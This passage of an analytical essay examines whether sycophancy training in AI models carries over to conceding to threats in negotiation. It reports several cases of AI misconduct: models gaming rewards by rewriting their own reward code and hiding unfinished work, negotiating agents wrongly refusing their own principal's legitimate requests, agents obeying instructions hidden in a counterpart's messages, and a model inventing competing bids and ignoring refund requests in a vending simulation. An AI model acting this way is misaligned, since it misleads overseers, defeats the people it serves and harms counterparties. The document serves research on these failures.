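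A small bias in the ratings can still have a large effect, because training amplifies it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* with public reward models, programs that score answers as human raters would. For each message in which a user suggested something false, they scored 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements scored higher on average for 30–40% of the messages. When the researchers generated many answers to a message and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy became more common on the messages where endorsements had scored higher and rarer on the rest.

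Preference training therefore rewards yielding to users only some of the time, and it may also be strengthening a tendency the model already had. Persona vectors are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed several of them through the first stage of training. By the end of that stage, before any rater was involved, "sycophantic" and "evil" were the two personas that appeared most often in the model's text.

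### A bonus for yielding and a penalty for refusing

Developers usually turn raters' choices into rewards with the Bradley–Terry formula. If answer A has reward r(A) and answer B has reward r(B), the chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If agreeing with the owner in case A earns a reward of 1 and contradicting him earns 0, the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater prefers agreement. If agreeing earns 0 and contradicting him earns −1, the difference is still 1, so the chance is still 73%. No number of raters' choices would show which situation holds. As Shapira and colleagues put it, the choices determine the rewards only up to a constant.

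The next stage of training doesn't distinguish a bonus for agreement from an equal penalty for contradiction either. In the standard theory, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^βr, where r is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly rewards change the probabilities, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If β is 1, an agent that agreed 20% of the time will agree 40% of the time after training, whether agreement earned a bonus of 1 or contradiction a penalty of 1. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a newer method, GRPO, in their training experiment. It subtracts the average reward of a group of answers before it updates the model, which also removes the constant difference between the two reward schemes.

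Nobody can tell from the training signal whether a model has learned to seek approval or to avoid disapproval. This is the best technical case for treating approval-seeking and conceding to threats as a single disposition. Approval rewards yielding, and a threat penalises refusing. If the two are indistinguishable in training, a model that has learned to respond to one might be expected to respond to the other.

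However, the equivalence holds only if every answer is either a yes or a no. Suppose the agent can also refer the matter to its manager, and that it starts by yielding 20% of the time, refusing 60% and referring 20%. The table shows what the same training would do with β set to 1.

| Answer | Before training | After a bonus of 1 for yielding | After a penalty of 1 for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
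| Yields | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| Refuses | 60% | 45% | 36% |
| Refers the matter to its manager | 20% | 15% | 32% |

Rewarding a model for yielding makes referral less common, while penalizing it for refusing makes referral more common. A model trained with penalties might therefore have learned to stall rather than give in.

The formula also compares only answers to the same message. If raters reward agreement with an insistent owner, their ratings determine how two answers to that owner compare. The formula does not link that comparison to the one between two answers to a threatening supplier. A model trained on those ratings may also learn to concede to the supplier, but that depends on how it generalises, which the formula does not determine.

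Finally, the supplier's threat differs from a penalty in training. A training penalty changes the model so that it gives a certain answer less often, whereas the threat is a sentence the agent reads about damage to the firm. A rater who later looked at the exchange might well mark the agent down for paying. The equivalence shows that seeking a rater's approval is hard to tell apart from avoiding the same rater's disapproval, but it doesn't show that either is the same as avoiding a loss that somebody else has threatened.

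### What narrow training changes elsewhere

A model rewarded for agreeing with users could learn to please the user, to agree with whoever is speaking, or to give in to insistence, among other things. All of these get the same reward in training, so the differences appear only in situations that the training didn't include.

Shapira and colleagues offer one reason to expect the narrow lesson. They conjecture that raters favour agreement partly because they are judging answers to their own questions and like answers that match their beliefs. If so, training rewards the model for agreeing with the person it is serving, but not for agreeing with anyone else.

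The best-known evidence for a broader lesson comes from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which Carson Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks it could cheat at. The first rewarded it for echoing a user's political views, and a later one for altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its own reward. It rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. A model that hadn't been through the series never did so in 100,000 trials. Retraining the model not to cheat at the early tasks reduced the tampering but didn't eliminate it.

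This shows that bad habits can spread from the training tasks to others. But the model had already practised several kinds of cheating, and echoing a user was the mildest. The habit that spread was also a tendency to get rewards by illegitimate means, and a model can rewrite its own reward without conceding to anyone.

More recent experiments mostly do the reverse, training a broad trait and measuring its effect on sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that they expected to encourage sycophancy. They had an AI judge reward copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, for these values and reward other copies for the opposite values. The judge's criteria for social harmony included avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, the copies rewarded for the chosen values agreed inappropriately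 with users in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for the copies rewarded for the opposite values. Training on another 20 values, chosen at random, increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others. They also cite Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training models to be warm can make them more sycophantic.

These results suggest that a model trained to be kind may also become too agreeable. The argument about threats depends on the reverse effect, in which a model trained to agree with users also starts giving way in other situations. The closest evidence for that covers only sycophancy. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports that brief training on artificial examples made Google's Flan-PaLM models repeat users' opinions up to 10% less often. The training also stopped the larger models from accepting users' incorrect sums.

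Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages from invented users, each written to tempt the model into endorsing a doubtful claim. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, while adding somebody else's profile hardly changed it. This fits a narrow tendency to please the person being answered. The effect was almost the same for highly and moderately consequential claims, so the models don't appear to have been weighing the consequences of agreeing.

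The models also agreed inappropriately with 34% of the messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, but with only 14% of those from users who seemed open to it. This fits a broader tendency to give way to resistance, but the models may instead have agreed because closed-minded users seemed harder to please in any other way. No user in the experiment threatened anything, so it can't show whether the same models would give way to a supplier who did.

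### Training that makes agents ignore warnings

If agreeing with users and conceding to threats shared a cause, training a model not to give in to users could reduce both. Such training does have effects beyond its target, but some are unwelcome. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared two reasons for a model to change its answer. In one test, the model had answered correctly and the user said, in effect, "I think it's something else. Are you sure?" In the other, the model had answered wrongly and then received a note with evidence for the right answer. The model should keep its answer in the first test and change it in the second.

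Researchers trained four small open models on examples of holding firm under pressure. On a set of factual claims, Llama-3.1-8B then gave in to pressure 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its mistakes 54 points less often when shown evidence. On questions about little-known people and works, the same kind of training improved both results. But three of the four models lost some of their ability to respond to evidence on three of the four sets of questions. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, had rarely given in before the training and gave in more often after it. Training models both to resist pressure and to respond to evidence reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

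Ma and colleagues found a likely reason: the model components that mattered most when a model gave in to pressure overlapped substantially with those that mattered when it responded to evidence. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) similarly reports that steering models away from sycophancy made them less likely to correct themselves, by an amount that depended on how long their replies were allowed to be. Vennemeyer and colleagues, however, could steer a model away from false agreement with almost no effect on true agreement, so the two may be easier to separate in some models or with some methods than with others.

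A purchasing agent trained to hold its position may ignore evidence. If a colleague warns it that the tax office will reject an unsigned filing, it may send the filing unsigned anyway. The same fault would affect how it handles threats. Suppose the agent's files show that the supplier in case B carried out 16 of its last 20 threats. The agent should conclude that the risk is far above the critical 25% and pay, but if training has taught it to discount what it reads after making up its mind, it will refuse. A developer who saw fewer payments might mistake the agent's worse estimates of p for better resistance to coercion.

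An agent that refuses to concede to threats could also reject reasonable offers. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026), which introduced SovereignNegotiation-Bench, included a simple program that never conceded anything. The other side walked out on it 97% of the time, and it served its principal properly in 13% of the scenarios. A program that shared useful evidence, kept secrets and asked its principal before making borderline deals served its principal properly in 92%.

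Better training can reduce the damage. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models on 1,000 questions they had got wrong, with a user tentatively suggesting the right answer. Models that had simply learned to distrust users could reject the true suggestion. Models rewarded for careful reasoning accepted between 65% and 80% of the corrections and still resisted false ones.

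### Whom the agent tries to please

Even a broad tendency to please would not necessarily help the supplier. The purchasing agent's owner doesn't want to lose 100 for nothing and would probably be annoyed if the agent paid, so an agent eager for the owner's approval has a reason to refuse. If the developer trains the agent on owners' ratings of its deals, the preference training that makes it flatter owners could also make it tougher on suppliers.

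Some agents behave somewhat like this. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes a simulation in which Claude ran a vending-machine business. While setting a record on the test, Claude invented competing bids, broke truces and ignored requests for refunds. A model that tried to please whoever it was dealing with would not have done these things. But the article describes no test of how Claude would respond to extortion, and a model that pursues profit this hard might also pay a blackmailer whenever paying cost less than refusing.

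The reply to this objection is that the agent may not know whom to please. Preference training mostly takes place in conversations with one other person, who is both the speaker and the person the agent should help. Huang and colleagues point out that the usual training goals of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty don't make clear whom the agent should serve, because an answer can be honest and useful to a counterpart and still cost the principal money. An agent could satisfy all three goals by telling a supplier the most its firm would pay. Such a disclosure would fit the habit of deferring to the current speaker, which Li and Shi blame for such failures.

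Some evidence suggests that a model's sycophancy depends on who seems to be speaking. In *Ask Don't Tell*, UK AISI found that models were more sycophantic towards a claim that began "I believe" than towards the same claim beginning "the user believes". If this extends to counterparts, an agent is likely to yield more often to a supplier's own words than to a summary of them. A tester could easily check this by giving the agent the threat in case B once as a direct message and once as a report of that message.

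Li and Shi tested their account on 13 models, each representing a principal against a counterpart played by another model. They counted a model as failing if it leaked a secret, gave way under pressure, weakened its principal's position in some other way or refused its own principal's legitimate requests. Nine models failed in less than 20% of cases. Three failed in more than half, but seldom because they were too obliging. They wrongly refused their principal's requests in 67% of the conversations and leaked secrets in only 3%. A habit of deferring to the current speaker can't explain these refusals, because the current speaker was the principal.

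The habit does seem to exist in a weaker form, in which the agent confuses its principal with its counterpart. Li and Shi instructed an agent to treat the counterpart as a hostile stranger, and it then refused its own principal on 9 of 12 requests chosen to expose the problem. When each message began with a label naming its sender, the number fell to 3. The sample is small, but the labels added no information about what the sender wanted. Liu hid instructions in the counterpart's messages, and 17 open models followed them in 5% to 57% of cases. A model that does this is treating the counterpart's text as if it came from its principal. This mistake about who has authority needn't involve any interest in the counterpart's approval.

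Studies of ordinary bargaining leave the same uncertainty. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that agents based on GPT-4o tended to make generous proposals that the other side was likely to accept, although they still did about as well as people. This fits Albayaydh and Zhao's suggestion that training for agreeableness leads to early concessions, but poor bargaining can look the same. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents information about what the other side wanted. The agents understood it and often responded to it, but they didn't consistently ask for something valuable in return. When they were required to name a trade for every concession, their individual moves looked shrewder, but the final agreements were no more efficient. An agent that gives things away because it can't plan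 a trade won't necessarily pay a blackmailer, because choosing whether to pay or refuse doesn't require planning a trade.

### What developers ask for

Developers have written rules for both kinds of yielding. *Claude's Constitution* tells Claude not to flatter people or be sycophantic, and says Anthropic doesn't want Claude's sense of security to depend on approval. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, say the assistant is there to help users, not to flatter or always agree with them.

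Both documents handle outside pressure by distinguishing principals from everyone else. Claude is supposed to treat instructions from people who aren't its principals as information, not orders. The Model Spec by default gives no authority to instructions in quoted text, attached files or tool outputs. These rules would stop an agent from obeying a supplier who simply told it to pay, but a threat doesn't depend on authority. "Pay or I'll spread the story" is information about a likely loss, and an agent that treats it purely as information will still pay if the loss is large and likely enough.

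*Claude's Constitution* goes further for a few absolute prohibitions, such as the one on helping to create weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Claude should respect these even if refusing means that someone will later retrain it to break them. In the terms of the critical-risk rule, no value of h is large enough to justify giving in. An absolute rule suits prohibitions like these, but it is too strict for a purchasing agent to apply to every invoice.

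Anthropic has also unintentionally changed how firmly a model deals with other agents. It trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly on business skills and on resisting hostile agents, but left this training out of the next model, Opus 4.8. According to the company's report on Opus 4.8, which Li and Shi quote, the training had accidentally contributed to dishonesty and other misbehaviour. The new model was more honest, but also "more susceptible to scammers" and less able to negotiate good deals.

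If honesty with people and firmness with counterparts came from the same disposition, both should have improved together, but one improved while the other got worse. The comparison isn't a clean test of the argument about threats, because honesty covers more than the absence of sycophancy, scammers usually deceive their targets instead of threatening them, and two versions of a model differ in many ways. Still, it is some evidence that making a model more candid with its users doesn't automatically make it a tougher negotiator.
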